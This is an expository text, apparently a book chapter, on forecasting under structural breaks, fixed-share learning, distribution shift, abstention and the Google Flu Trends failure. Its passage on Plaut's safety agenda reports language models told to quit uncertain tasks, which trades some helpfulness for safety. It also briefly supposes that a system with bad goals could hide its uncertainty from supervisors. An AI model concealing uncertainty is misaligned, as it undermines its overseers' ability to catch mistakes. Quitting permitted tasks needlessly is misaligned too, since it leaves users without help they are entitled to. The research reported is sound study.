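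The simplest alternative is to predict that the next value will equal the last one. This no-change rule contains no mean that could go out of date. Another option is to keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast, so after an error of −3 the forecaster lowers the next prediction by 3. The table gives the mean squared error of each rule.

| Period | Average value of the series | Old model | No change | Old model plus its last error |
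|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| First after the drop | 7 | 10 | 10.33 | 11 |
| Second | 5.5 | 10 | 3.58 | 2 |
| Third | 4.75 | 10 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4.38 | 10 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Much later | 4 | 10 | 1.33 | 2 |

None of the rules helps in the first period. After that, the average error of the no-change rule halves every period, from −3 to −1.5 to −0.75, and soon becomes negligible. Adding the last error removes the bias after one missed forecast, but it doubles the error variance when the mean is stable, because the correction carries the previous period's noise into the next forecast. Averaging the last four errors would raise that variance to only 1.25 times its uncorrected level, but the correction would take four periods to reach full size.

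The no-change rule adds 0.33 per period to the squared error in quiet times, while keeping the old model adds 9 per period after a break. Which is better depends on how often breaks occur and how quickly forecasters would otherwise notice them. Suppose they need four periods to replace the old mean with the new one. The drop then adds a total of 36 to the old model's squared errors and about 12 to those of the no-change rule. The difference of 24 equals the extra error from using the no-change rule for about 72 quiet periods, so with quarterly data the rule is better if such drops occur more often than once every 18 years. For small shifts, the old model is better. If the mean fell by only 1, the old model would err by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to its squared error, less than the 0.33 that the no-change rule adds in every period.

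### Japanese exports after 2008

Hendry and Mizon tested a robust rule of this kind on monthly Japanese exports. They fitted an autoregression to data from January 2000 to June 2008 and used it to forecast the annual change in the logarithm of exports, one month ahead, until June 2011. In the financial crisis exports collapsed. Hendry and Mizon put the fall at more than 70% year on year, but this is probably a change of 0.7 in the logarithm, which means that exports roughly halved. (A true fall of 70% would be a change of 1.2, outside the range of their graph.)

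The autoregression's forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low when they recovered. The robust rule took the latest annual change and added 0.95 times its change from the previous month's figure. This rule avoided the long runs of errors in one direction, but it overshot at turning points. Its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, was 0.098, compared with 0.124 for the autoregression.

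That is an improvement of about a fifth during an exceptional collapse. Without shifts, the robust rule appears to be much less accurate than the autoregression, although Hendry and Mizon describe the loss as small. The standard deviation they report for the errors in earlier months was 0.039 for the autoregression and 0.0755 for the robust rule, so the robust rule's squared errors were almost four times as large. At that rate, about 50 ordinary months would cancel everything it gained in the 36 months of the test. The comparison somewhat favours the autoregression, because Hendry and Mizon selected it to fit those earlier months and added two variables to account for unusual ones. The autoregression was also already nearly robust, since its forecasts treated most of each change as persistent. A model whose forecasts returned quickly to a fixed mean would probably have done worse in the crisis.

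Explaining a shift afterwards is much easier than forecasting through it. Hendry's method, impulse-indicator saturation, creates a variable for every observation that equals one at that observation and zero everywhere else. Its simplest form adds these variables to the model half at a time and keeps those that are statistically significant. This prevents old shifts from distorting the estimates, but it doesn't reveal when the next one will come. Knowing the cause of a shift may not help either. Oil prices, for example, explain much of past inflation, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation.

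### Keeping some weight on every hypothesis

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the mean has shifted could let the data choose between the old model and a robust rule. Ordinary Bayesian learning does this badly after a long quiet period, for the same reason that the two-coin learner took about 100 tosses to recover from a swap. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed an algorithm for such cases, known as fixed-share. Their "experts" can be any predictors, including models and simple rules. For log loss, the algorithm repeats two steps after every outcome:

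1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. Take a fixed fraction r of each weight and divide it equally among the other hypotheses.

With two hypotheses, the second step turns a weight w into (1 − r)w + r(1 − w), which is never less than r. If r is 0.01, the odds against either coin cannot exceed 99 to one, whereas they reached about 500 trillion to one under ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner would make the same updates if it believed that someone swaps the coins with probability r before each toss.

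In the earlier example of 100 tosses of the 0.7 coin followed by 100 of the 0.3 coin, fixed-share with r = 0.01 gives the true sequence of coins a prior weight of 1/2 × 0.01 × 0.99^198. The factors are the probabilities of starting with the right coin, swapping once and not swapping on the other 198 occasions. By the bound on a mixture's loss, fixed-share therefore loses at most 10.5 bits more than someone who knew which coin was in use at every toss, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning loses about 49 bits more. If nobody swaps the coins, fixed-share can lose up to 3.9 bits more than that person over the 200 tosses, and ordinary Bayesian learning at most 1 bit more.

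The same calculation works for n hypotheses, T outcomes and k switches. With the best choice of r, which is k/(T − 1), the extra loss is at most

log₂ n + k log₂(n − 1) + (T − 1) h(k/(T − 1))

where h(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The formula counts the bits needed to specify the starting hypothesis, the new hypothesis at each switch, and the times of the switches. Herbster and Warmuth also proved a guarantee for other losses, provided that each loss is at most 1. The extra loss then grows at most in proportion to k log n + k log(L/k), where L is the total loss of the best sequence of hypotheses with k switches. It doesn't depend on how long the sequence is.

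The next table applies the formula to 1,000 tosses of the two coins.

| Number of swaps | Maximum extra loss, in bits | Per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 82 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 470 | 0.470 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.000 |

A learner that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would lose only 0.119 bits per toss more than someone who knew the coin. Fixed-share's guarantee is better than this only if there are fewer than about 16 swaps in 1,000 tosses. With more frequent swaps, the guarantee is no longer useful, although fixed-share may do better than it guarantees.

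The forecaster must also choose r without knowing how many switches will occur. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune r automatically. The extra loss is at most that of learning a coin's bias from scratch, roughly 6 bits for 1,000 outcomes, but the method's memory use grows with the length of the sequence.

In the mean-shift example, the two hypotheses could be the old model, with an error variance of 1, and the no-change rule, with a variance of 1.33. Before the shift, the old model gains about 0.2 bits per period over the no-change rule. After 100 such periods, an ordinary Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights would typically need about five periods after the drop to prefer the no-change rule. Fixed-share with r = 0.01 usually keeps a few per cent of the weight on the no-change rule, so it would need about two. A model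 with a mean of 4 would be better still, but the forecaster would have had to think of it beforehand. Like the regret guarantees for misspecified learners, the fixed-share guarantee compares the learner only with the hypotheses it has.

### Frequent and arbitrary changes

No algorithm can guarantee good predictions if there is no limit on how often the process changes. Suppose one coin has heads on both sides and another has tails on both sides, and someone may swap them before any toss. A person who saw which coin was in use would predict every toss correctly. But the swaps can produce any sequence of heads and tails, including the one that Putnam's argument constructs against a given learner. Even if the swaps are random and all sequences are equally likely, a learner that sees only past outcomes loses at least 1 bit per toss on average, so it does no better than always predicting 1/2.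 Hendry and Mizon make the point less formally about economic data, writing that reliable inference would be essentially impossible if the process changed unexpectedly at almost every observation.

This argument applies only if changes are both frequent and arbitrary. If someone swapped the coins before every toss, a learner with the hypothesis "the coins always alternate" would soon predict perfectly. If the swaps were arbitrary but rare, the learner could lose a few bits on each one and predict well in between. Learning in a changing world thus relies on something that stays the same, such as the pattern of changes or their rarity.

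A forecaster can estimate from history how often the mean has shifted, but using that estimate assumes that future shifts will be about as frequent as past ones. This is Hume's assumption again, applied to the rate of change. It may well be safer than assuming that the mean never shifts, but trying to prove it from experience would be circular in the same way.

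## A regression moved to new inputs: what distribution shift does in each case

The economic models failed because the economy changed. A learner can also fail when the world stays the same, if people use it on inputs unlike those it learned from. Both are examples of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the learner is used on. The harm a shift causes depends on which kind of uncertainty the learner already had.

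### One curve, four outcomes

Suppose y = x², without noise. A learner receives many examples with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, then must predict y for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2.

If the learner's hypothesis space is the set of quadratics, three examples determine the curve. The shift then does no harm, because every later prediction is correct even though all the inputs are new.

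Now suppose the space contains only straight lines. The best line for the training inputs is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. Between 1 and 2 its error is 1.34, about 240 times as large. The learner was misspecified from the start, but this added little error in training because a short piece of the curve is almost straight. Another line, 3x − 13/6, has an error of only 0.0056 on the new inputs, so nearly all of the 1.34 comes from fitting the line to the training inputs.

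Underspecification can cause even larger errors, including when the learner fits its training data perfectly. Suppose the only hypotheses are x² and x² + 5·max(0, x − 1). They are identical up to x = 1, but at x = 2 they predict 4 and 9. A learner that picks the wrong one has a mean squared error of 8.33 on the new inputs. A learner that averages their predictions has an error of 2.08, whichever hypothesis is true.

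Finally, suppose the curve itself rises to x² + 1 when the learner moves to the new inputs. This is nonstationarity, and even the learner that fits quadratics now has a mean squared error of 1.

When the loss identity for the coins is adapted to squared error, the shift term accounts for almost all of the loss in all three failures. Measuring y again at an old input would show whether the curve had changed. At x = 0.5, y would be 1.25 if the curve had changed and still 0.25 in the other cases.

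Noise can make a shift harmful even when the hypothesis space contains the true curve and that curve stays the same. Suppose the learner has 100 evenly spaced training examples, and each value of y includes noise with variance 0.01. The table gives the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one.

| Hypothesis space | Inputs from 0 to 1 | Inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.0058 | 1.34 |
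| Quadratics | 0.0003 | 0.026 |
| Cubics | 0.0004 | 0.59 |

The cubics include x², so a learner that uses them is not misspecified, but small errors in its coefficients cause prediction errors that grow quickly outside the training range. A test on held-out examples between 0 and 1 would hardly distinguish the cubics from the quadratics, but on the new inputs the cubics' error is 23 times as large.

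### What can shift

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) classifies shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of output to input stays the same, as when a delivery drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. In label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, but each output still goes with the same kinds of input, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the underlying process changes, suddenly or gradually, as when a drone's motors wear out and its model of its own flight becomes inaccurate.

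Label shift can make a detector wrong even when pedestrians look the same in both countries. Suppose a certain dark shape is 20 times as common in pictures with a pedestrian as in pictures without one. If 1% of all pictures in the first country contain a pedestrian, a picture with the shape contains one with probability 17%. If 5% do in the second country, the probability is 51%. A detector that was exactly right in the first country therefore gives too low a probability in the second. Anyone who knows the new frequency can easily correct this by rescaling the odds.

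People often call unfamiliar data "out of distribution". Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition, which requires only that two distributions differ. By that definition, a learner trained on inputs from 0 to 2 and used on inputs from 1 to 2 faces out-of-distribution data, even though all the new inputs fall within the training range. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Pixelated versions of the training pictures would be a transformed distribution, and X-rays from another hospital would be a related one. A complement distribution contains what the training distribution leaves out, such as cars for a classifier of birds, and a synthetic distribution is artificial. Farquhar and Gal worry that researchers may make progress on one type and believe they have made progress on all of them.

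### Reweighting the training data

When the old and new inputs overlap, covariate shift has a classical remedy. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and people will use the learner only between 1 and 2. The best straight line for the training inputs is 2x − 2/3, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 between 1 and 2. Reweighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio

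w(x) = density of x in use / density of x in training

Here w is 2 for inputs above 1 and 0 for those below. The best line under these weights is 3x − 13/6, which reduces the error to 0.0056.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio is the best choice of weights, as measured by expected KL divergence, when the sample is large and the model is misspecified. Equal weights are best if the model is correct.

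Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why a correct model needs no adjustment when the input distribution changes. At any input x, no hypothesis has a lower expected log loss than the true one, because the difference is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. The true hypothesis is therefore best under every input distribution. A misspecified model has no hypothesis that is best at every input. For example, a straight line can cross the curve at no more than two points, and the input distribution determines where it should cross.

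Reweighting a correct model wastes data. In the example from 0 to 2, it discards half of the training set. With n examples and noise of variance s, a quadratic fitted without weights has an average squared error of about 3s/n between 1 and 2, and reweighting doubles this to 6s/n. Even for the straight line, the extra variance can outweigh the benefit; if s = 1, reweighting helps only with more than about 24 examples. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira found that the best weights lie between no reweighting and full reweighting, and chose them with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss.

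In the original example, where training stops at 1 and use begins there, reweighting is impossible. The density ratio is zero at every training example, and there is nothing between 1 and 2 to give more weight to. The quadratic learner needs no such help. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this side of Shimodaira's result. Maximum likelihood chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total log loss on the training data. When the model is correct and the sample is large enough, Ge and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if the inputs don't overlap. The error is proportional to

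Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where the matrix I_S measures how precisely a training example determines the parameters, I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter in use, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the noisy quadratic, the trace is 3 when the inputs stay between 0 and 1 and 255 when they move to between 1 and 2. This is why the table shows an error about 85 times as large.

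Ge and colleagues suggest that it is becoming reasonable to assume the model is correct, since large modern networks can represent almost anything. But their theorem also requires the training data to determine every parameter. A learner that has to estimate how sharply the curve bends at x = 1 violates this condition, because inputs below 1 contain no information about the bend. Large networks that can fit their data in many ways violate it too. A larger hypothesis space may therefore remove misspecification but introduce underspecification, and reweighting the old examples can't show which of the hypotheses that fit them is correct.

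### A bound with a term for each source of error

Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, derive a general limit on a learner's error after a shift. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. For two coins, this is the difference between their probabilities of heads, so the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin are 0.4 apart.

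The proof treats the error as a journey from the learner's prediction to the truth. The direct route can't be longer than a route with stops, and Sloman and colleagues stop at the best hypothesis in the space and at the training distribution. This gives three distances:

- C, from the prediction to the best hypothesis, which is large when data are scarce
- B, from the best hypothesis to the training distribution, which is large when the model is too restricted
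- D, from the training distribution to the distribution in use, which is the amount of shift

Their theorem also covers a target chosen at random from a group, such as one hospital out of many. If V measures how much the members of the group vary, then for any positive α

P(error ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ V/α²

With a single fixed target, V is zero and the error is at most B + C + D. A further result for log loss adds the target's entropy.

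Three of the four kinds of uncertainty have clear counterparts here. Entropy is stochasticity, B is misspecification, and C includes the underspecification that more data from the same source would remove. D corresponds to nonstationarity but is harder to interpret. Sloman and colleagues note that D is zero under covariate shift, because the relation between input and output hasn't changed. The straight line's error still rises to 1.34, so the bound can hold only if B and C refer to the new inputs. The line's failure then counts as model restriction, and the tie between x² and its rival counts as data scarcity, although no number of examples between 0 and 1 would break it. If D were instead defined on whole input-output pairs, it would take its maximum value of 1 even for the quadratic learner that makes no mistakes.

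The paper's second version of the bound measures shift as how much worse the learner's best hypothesis fits the new distribution than it fits the old one. Suppose a learner is certain that heads has probability 0.7, the training coin gave heads with probability 0.6, and the new coin gives heads with probability 0.7. The first version allows an error of 0.2, with 0.1 from restriction and 0.1 from shift, although the prediction is perfect. In the second version the shift is −0.1, which cancels the restriction and gives the correct error of zero.

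The first version can also be loose under negative transfer, when learning from the old data makes later predictions worse. If someone swaps the 0.7 coin for the 0.3 coin, an untrained learner that gave heads 1/2 would have an error of 0.2, although the bound allows 0.6. A learner that had mastered the old coin would have an error of 0.4. Sloman and colleagues admit that the bound is least useful to the learners that most need guidance. A learner also can't calculate the terms without knowing the distributions it is trying to learn. The bound is more useful for thinking about trade-offs, such as whether a hospital should train a model on its own few records or on plentiful data from elsewhere, which reduces C but increases D.

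### What works on real data

Many researchers try to prepare models for unseen shifts by training on several sources at once, an approach called domain generalisation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed, a benchmark that compared 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions, showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, then showed that large losses in performance remained under natural shifts, even for methods that did very well on artificial ones.

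More recent methods do better on some of these tests. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results for PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three of these styles and then classifies images in the fourth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the methods.

| Method | New style: photographs | New style: sketches | Average of all four |
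|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.9 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| IRM | 95.8 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| CORAL | 95.1 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| SAGM | 96.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 |
| GMoE | 98.9 | 76.7 | 87.3 |

IRM is designed to find features that predict the label in the same way in every source, and CORAL makes the features' statistics match across sources. Neither beats ordinary training on average. SAGM steers training toward network weights that still fit the data when the weights change slightly, and GMoE sends different pictures through different parts of the network. Both beat ordinary training by about three points, but GMoE gains nothing on sketches, the style on which ordinary training does nearly worst. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) gives another reason for caution about such scores, arguing that standard benchmarks are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the models have already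 seen similar or identical pictures.

*Contextures* (2025) cites a large study that found reweighting no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. Shimodaira's result suggests one reason, since a network that can fit every example has little misfit for the weights to redistribute. Reweighting may also address the wrong problem. It corrects for covariate shift, but *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites evidence that the relation of output to input often changes in real data, which is a different kind of shift.

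Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. *Contextures* describes it as prone to overfitting, but *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves better error bounds after a shift for robust methods than for ordinary training. However, a better bound doesn't ensure a smaller error. Sinha and colleagues note that the right distance is often unclear.

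Text classifiers show a similar pattern to image models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard methods for closing an accuracy gap of 8.4 percentage points on datasets left out of training. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The features that identified a text's source dataset overlapped with those the task required, so removing them also removed useful information.

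The remedies that have worked best add new information. Sinha and colleagues report that models often generalise best after training on larger and more varied datasets, or when engineers build in known regularities, such as the fact that rotating an object doesn't change what it is. They add that even unlabelled examples from the new setting often improve results a lot. For the straight line, a few labelled examples between 1 and 2 would help more than any number of examples between 0 and 1.

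### Declining to answer

A learner that can't generalise reliably may still avoid harm by declining to answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and declined cases. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and asking a person instead carries a loss of 1. If the learner's answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is above 0.9.

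*GLiDE* (2026) describes such a policy by its coverage, the share of questions the learner answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A learner that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 4 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Neither figure shows what happens to the 20 deferred questions. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that whether a system is acceptable depends on what happens to deferred cases as well as on the deferral rate.

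The policy works only if confidence falls where errors become more common, and under distribution shift that often doesn't happen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. On clean images, dropping the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As the researchers corrupted the images more severely, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, dropping those cases lowered accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) likewise found that selective classifiers became confidently wrong as covariate shift grew, in tests that included tissue images from hospitals absent from training. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model's confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames of each video.

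The curve example helps explain these results. A learner that keeps both tied hypotheses can calculate their disagreement, 5(x − 1), and decline to answer when it is too large. The straight-line learner makes large errors between 1 and 2 but has no disagreement to measure. If the curve changes, even comparing new inputs with old ones may not reveal the change, because the inputs can stay the same.

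Instead of relying on the learner's own confidence, developers can use a separate monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. An input of 1.5 is unfamiliar to the quadratic learner, but its prediction there is correct, so an alarm would be unnecessary. The straight-line learner is wrong by 0.17 at x = 0, but a monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs would miss this error because the input is familiar.

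Developers can also train a model to choose "I don't know" as one of its answers. *GLiDE* distinguishes this from deferral, where the user sets a threshold after the model outputs its probabilities. But the model learns from training examples when to choose this answer, so this behaviour may also fail to carry over to new conditions.

### Shift that training cannot remove

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut bases a research agenda on the idea that AI systems should recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously. He considers three alternatives. Developers could try to include every possible situation in training, but there are too many, and new ones keep arising. They could train a system that always generalises correctly, but the training data may not determine what is correct. People could supervise the system constantly, but this becomes impractical with many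 systems, and a person may react too slowly. A second AI system acting as supervisor could make the same mistakes.

Plaut's example of undetermined data is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on it. The robot's training is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral. This is the same type of underspecification as the coin at table B, because more practice on surfaces without a vase would never settle the question.

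A robot also trained on human writing would have learned that people rarely want their vases broken, which weakens the example. Plaut accepts that developers could add vases to the training data, but argues that they can't do this for everything. Broad training helps less when the answer depends on the particular owner, who may regard a cracked vase by the sink as rubbish or as an heirloom.

Plaut therefore proposes that a system should ask a supervisor for help when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and do nothing or something known to be safe until help arrives. Asking won't reduce uncertainty that is due to chance, but he would still leave a risky decision to the supervisor. A system with bad goals could hide its uncertainty, but Plaut replies that asking for help is meant as part of training a system to have good goals, not as a way to catch one with bad goals.

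His group tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. The researchers then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared rules for when to do so. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of them was an ensemble, which can't give a warning if all its members have learned to go to the wall.

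Two simple rules did best, though with only moderate success. One was to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which makes a request more likely the longer a level takes. Plaut notes that waiting for a level to take a long time works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

With language models, his group tested quitting instead of asking. Twelve models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test an instruction to be careful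 that left out quitting, so the gain may come from the general emphasis on safety.

Plaut also describes two theorems about irreversible mistakes. If one action leads to reward forever and another to none forever, an agent can't learn which is which by trying them. The first theorem covers an algorithm that asks a mentor for help less and less often, while its average reward approaches the mentor's. The second covers an algorithm that has no mentor, takes a safe fallback action in very unfamiliar situations, and experiments only in situations close to what it knows.

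Both theorems assume that what the agent has learned remains roughly valid in similar situations. For the curve, suppose a learner knew that no rival to x² could diverge from it faster than x² + 5·max(0, x − 1) does. These two functions differ by only 0.5 at x = 1.1, so a learner that could tolerate that error would answer up to 1.1 and ask for help beyond it. But the learner can't get that knowledge from examples between 0 and 1. The assumption can also fail. In CoinRun, a picture of the level with the coin moved is almost identical to one from training but requires a different action.

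## Google Flu Trends: a failure with disputed causes

In CoinRun the researchers moved the coin themselves, so they knew what had changed when the agent failed. Investigators of real failures rarely know this. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from web searches. It missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic and greatly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13. Critics have offered diagnoses that correspond to underspecification, misspecification and nonstationarity, and there is some evidence for each.

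### From 50 million searches to 45

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures appear one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tried to cut the delay to about a day. They tested each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States separately and ranked them by how closely their frequency followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then added up the frequencies of the top-ranked searches and found that using the top 45 gave the best estimates for data left out of the fitting.

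The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

where P is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that are among the 45, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). When P and Q are small, P is nearly proportional to a fixed power of Q. If β₁ were 1, twice as many searches would mean about twice as many visits, whatever had prompted people to search.

Ginsberg and colleagues fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures. On 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the average correlation was 0.97. The CDC published no figures outside the flu season, so the model had no summer data. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried but healthy people might search more during a pandemic and inflate the estimates. They did not intend the system to replace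 traditional surveillance.

### The record

A new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured how far flu-like illness rose above its usual level for the time of year. In the first wave, Google's estimates captured only 3% of this excess nationally.

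In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one fitted partly to data from the first wave. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the new model used about 160 searches, only 11 of which were in the original.

The new model later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013 (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022, *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*). Olson and colleagues found that the excess it estimated for the winter of 2012–13 was 2.7 times the real one. Google's figure peaked at 10.6% of visits, three weeks after the CDC's peaked at 6.1%. The overestimates made headlines in February 2013, and Lazer and colleagues published the best-known analysis of them in 2014. Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014, then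 closed the service in 2015.

The original paper measured accuracy by correlation, which barely reflected this failure. In 2012–13 the squared correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures was still 0.90, because errors of scale do not affect correlation. For example, estimates that are always three times the true values correlate perfectly with them.

### Too many candidates for too few winters

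One explanation is that, with 50 million candidate search terms, it was easy to find some that matched the 1,152 data points without measuring flu. This is easier when fewer of the points are independent. If all 1,152 were independent, the best of 50 million random series would correlate with them at only about 0.16. With 20 independent points, the best would reach about 0.9. The training data came from four winters, and neighbouring weeks and regions resemble each other, so the effective number of independent points was far below 1,152.

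The test on later weeks makes coincidence unlikely, because a chance match would probably not have lasted. But the test could not distinguish searches that follow flu from searches that follow winter, since the test weeks also came from the flu season. Of the 100 best-matching searches, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. None of these was among the 45 searches the model used, but searches about illness can follow winter too. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the search volume in the original model.

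During the pandemic, searches that had previously tracked flu about equally well began to differ in accuracy. Cook and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of several searches. Before 2009, the models for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the CDC's figures closely. During the pandemic, the "symptoms of flu" model still did, but the other two gave estimates that were clearly too low. The two full models also diverged. The original model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave, while the revised model's went from 0.94 to 0.95. The typical error in the first wave was 0.8 percentage points for the original model and 0.1 for the revised one.

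This is what underspecification would look like, but the revised model had already been trained on data from the first wave, so its success there was not a prediction. The original model's low correlation is also not robust. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage, and Olson and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.91 for the same model in the early wave. The comparison of single searches is stronger evidence because it shows directly that searches with similar past performance could give different estimates for a new kind of outbreak.

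It doesn't show why they disagreed. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they catch flu in summer, which would mean that the winter data didn't determine how searches relate to doctor visits in summer. But they also note that people with mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would mean that the relation itself had changed.

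### One fixed relation

The second diagnosis is that the formula was at fault. It treated a search by someone with a fever the same as a search by someone who had just watched the news. If the mixture of ill and worried people varies, no single pair of β₀ and β₁ can be right every week. The formula also left out the CDC's recent figures, although flu levels change gradually and follow a yearly cycle. Because it added all the searches together, it could not reduce the weight of a search term that had stopped being useful.

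The system's errors were partly predictable, which supports this diagnosis. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, and the errors varied with the time of year. Better use of the available information would have removed these patterns. However, a model that was once correct and has gone out of date also repeats the same error, as the economic forecasts did after the drop in the mean. The patterns therefore don't prove that Google's formula was wrong from the beginning.

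### A changing search engine and a worried public

Google constantly changes its search engine, which affects what people search for. In June 2011 it announced that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might next look up its treatment. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough would return possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors in Google Flu Trends. The changes to the search engine may therefore have made the flu estimates worse.

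Changes in public attention may also have contributed. Heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 may have prompted a surge of searches by healthy people, which would explain why the estimates rose so far above the CDC's figures that winter, but not why they were too high for two years, including quiet summers. A lasting change to the search engine explains those two years better, although the timing supports this only weakly, because regional errors were already large in the winter before the first such change was announced.

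Katsikopoulos and colleagues add that the first two versions of the model became less accurate with age. Olson and colleagues found a related drop in the national squared correlation, from 0.91 on the data used for fitting to 0.64 in later use for the original model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for its successor. Nonstationarity would produce such a drop, but so would underspecification, because searches that match the training data by accident also do worse on new data.

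### Last week's rate as a forecast

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that predicts this week's rate will equal last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the average absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The CDC often revises its figures as late reports arrive, so the rule's advantage could have come from corrections that nobody had at the time. When they used the figures as first released, for the weeks where these were available, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

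The rule does well for the same reason as the no-change rule in economics, and its success shows that the early correlations proved little. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.96 between last week's rate and the current one, compared with 0.88 for Google's estimates.

But we can't use the rule to identify the cause of Google's errors, because it avoids all three suspected faults. It uses no search terms that could be badly chosen, relies on no relation between searching and illness, and uses no data more than a week old.

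Katsikopoulos and colleagues recommend simple rules for unstable conditions. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts accurate and warns against confusing it with adaptability. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results supports this objection. Using the previous year's rate is just as simple as using last week's, but its average error was higher, at 0.73.

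### Refitting every week

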